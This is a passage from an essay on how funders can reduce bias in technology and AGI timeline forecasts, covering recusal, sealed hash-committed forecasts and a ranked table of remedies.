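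For the spinal-cord donor, a briefing might cover how long regulators take to approve implants and who would pay for the surgery. It could also correct the honest mistake that Tichy suspected, of underestimating how long people take to adopt an invention. But a wider range isn't necessarily less biased. The donor could widen his range from "2050 to 2070" to "2040 to 2080" without changing his median of 2060. In Mayraz's model, a wish also has more effect on an uncertain forecast, so a method that only makes people less certain could increase wishful thinking.

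In the randomised mock lawsuit experiment, listing the weaknesses in their own case removed most of the students' bias. A funder could ask each forecaster to write the best case for a date fifteen years earlier and another for a date fifteen years later before giving a number. This takes an afternoon and targets motivated reasoning more directly, although the evidence comes from a lawsuit and not from technology forecasts.

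### Recusal and sealed forecasts

Recusal means that the person with a stake in the forecast doesn't make it. The donor could give his evidence to three scientists who receive no money from him, and publish their predicted date instead of his. This prevents him from skewing the date, whether strategically or through wishful thinking, but he might still choose scientists who already agree with him, so somebody else should choose them.

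The best evidence that separating judgement from interest reduces bias comes from American investment banks, where reforms made share recommendations less optimistic. But the banks' earnings forecasts became less accurate, and a foundation that excludes its best-informed people from forecasting could lose accuracy too. Letting those people supply facts but not set the final number seems a sensible compromise. Recusal should also start early, because bias caused by a role can persist after people leave it.

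Forecasters sometimes have a good reason not to publish a date, such as the fear that it will encourage a race to build AI or that grantees will copy it. They can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast, which keeps the date secret now and lets them prove later what it was.

The forecaster writes a sentence such as "My median for AGI is 2041", adds a long string of random characters, and runs the text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 64-character code. The forecaster publishes only the code. Years later, they release the original text, and anyone can run it through the same function to check that the code matches. Changing 2041 to 2042 would produce a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find another text that gives the same one.

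There are few plausible years, so without the random characters a reader could try the sentence with every year from 2027 to 2100 until one matched.

A dishonest forecaster could still publish ten codes, each hiding a different date, and later reveal only the most accurate one. To prevent this, an independent organisation could accept one code per person for each question and set the date for revealing all the forecasts. It should also list anyone who refuses to reveal their forecast, since people will most want to hide their worst ones.

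Sealing a forecast mainly reduces strategic distortion, because the forecaster has no immediate audience to influence. It doesn't change what the forecaster sincerely believes. But a funder that sealed a forecast before making its first grant in a field would create the dated record needed to test for bias.

### What should a funder try first?

The order below seems reasonable for a foundation that wants more accurate forecasts and has limited money. It starts with cheap remedies that have some experimental support. The costs are rough judgements except where a funder has published a figure.

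| Rank | Remedy | What it mainly blocks | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing the case for earlier and later dates first | Motivated reasoning | A few hours | Strong in one experiment, untested on timelines |
| 2 | Recusal from the final number | Strategic forecasts and motivated reasoning | Low, plus some lost knowledge | Indirect, from bank analysts |
| 3 | Forecasts from several outside groups | All three, if the groups differ | Moderate, and falling with AI | Mixed: little overall bias on Metaculus, but poor accuracy |
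| 4 | Sealed forecasts | Strategic forecasts | Almost nothing | Sound in principle, no trials of its effect on bias |
| 5 | Briefings on regulation and adoption | Overconfidence | Moderate | One pilot study |
| 6 | Proper scoring rules | Strategic forecasts | Moderate | Sound in theory, weak in experiments and for distant dates |
| 7 | Prizes for critics | Motivated reasoning | $300,000 in 2023 | Little change in the judges' views |
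| 8 | Disclosure alone | Nothing directly | Almost nothing | Can help or backfire |

Prizes would rank higher if they had an outside jury and a published count of the entries on each side. Scoring rules would also rank higher if the foundation used them for staff forecasts of the next two or three years, when it can still pay the staff and they can still learn from the result.
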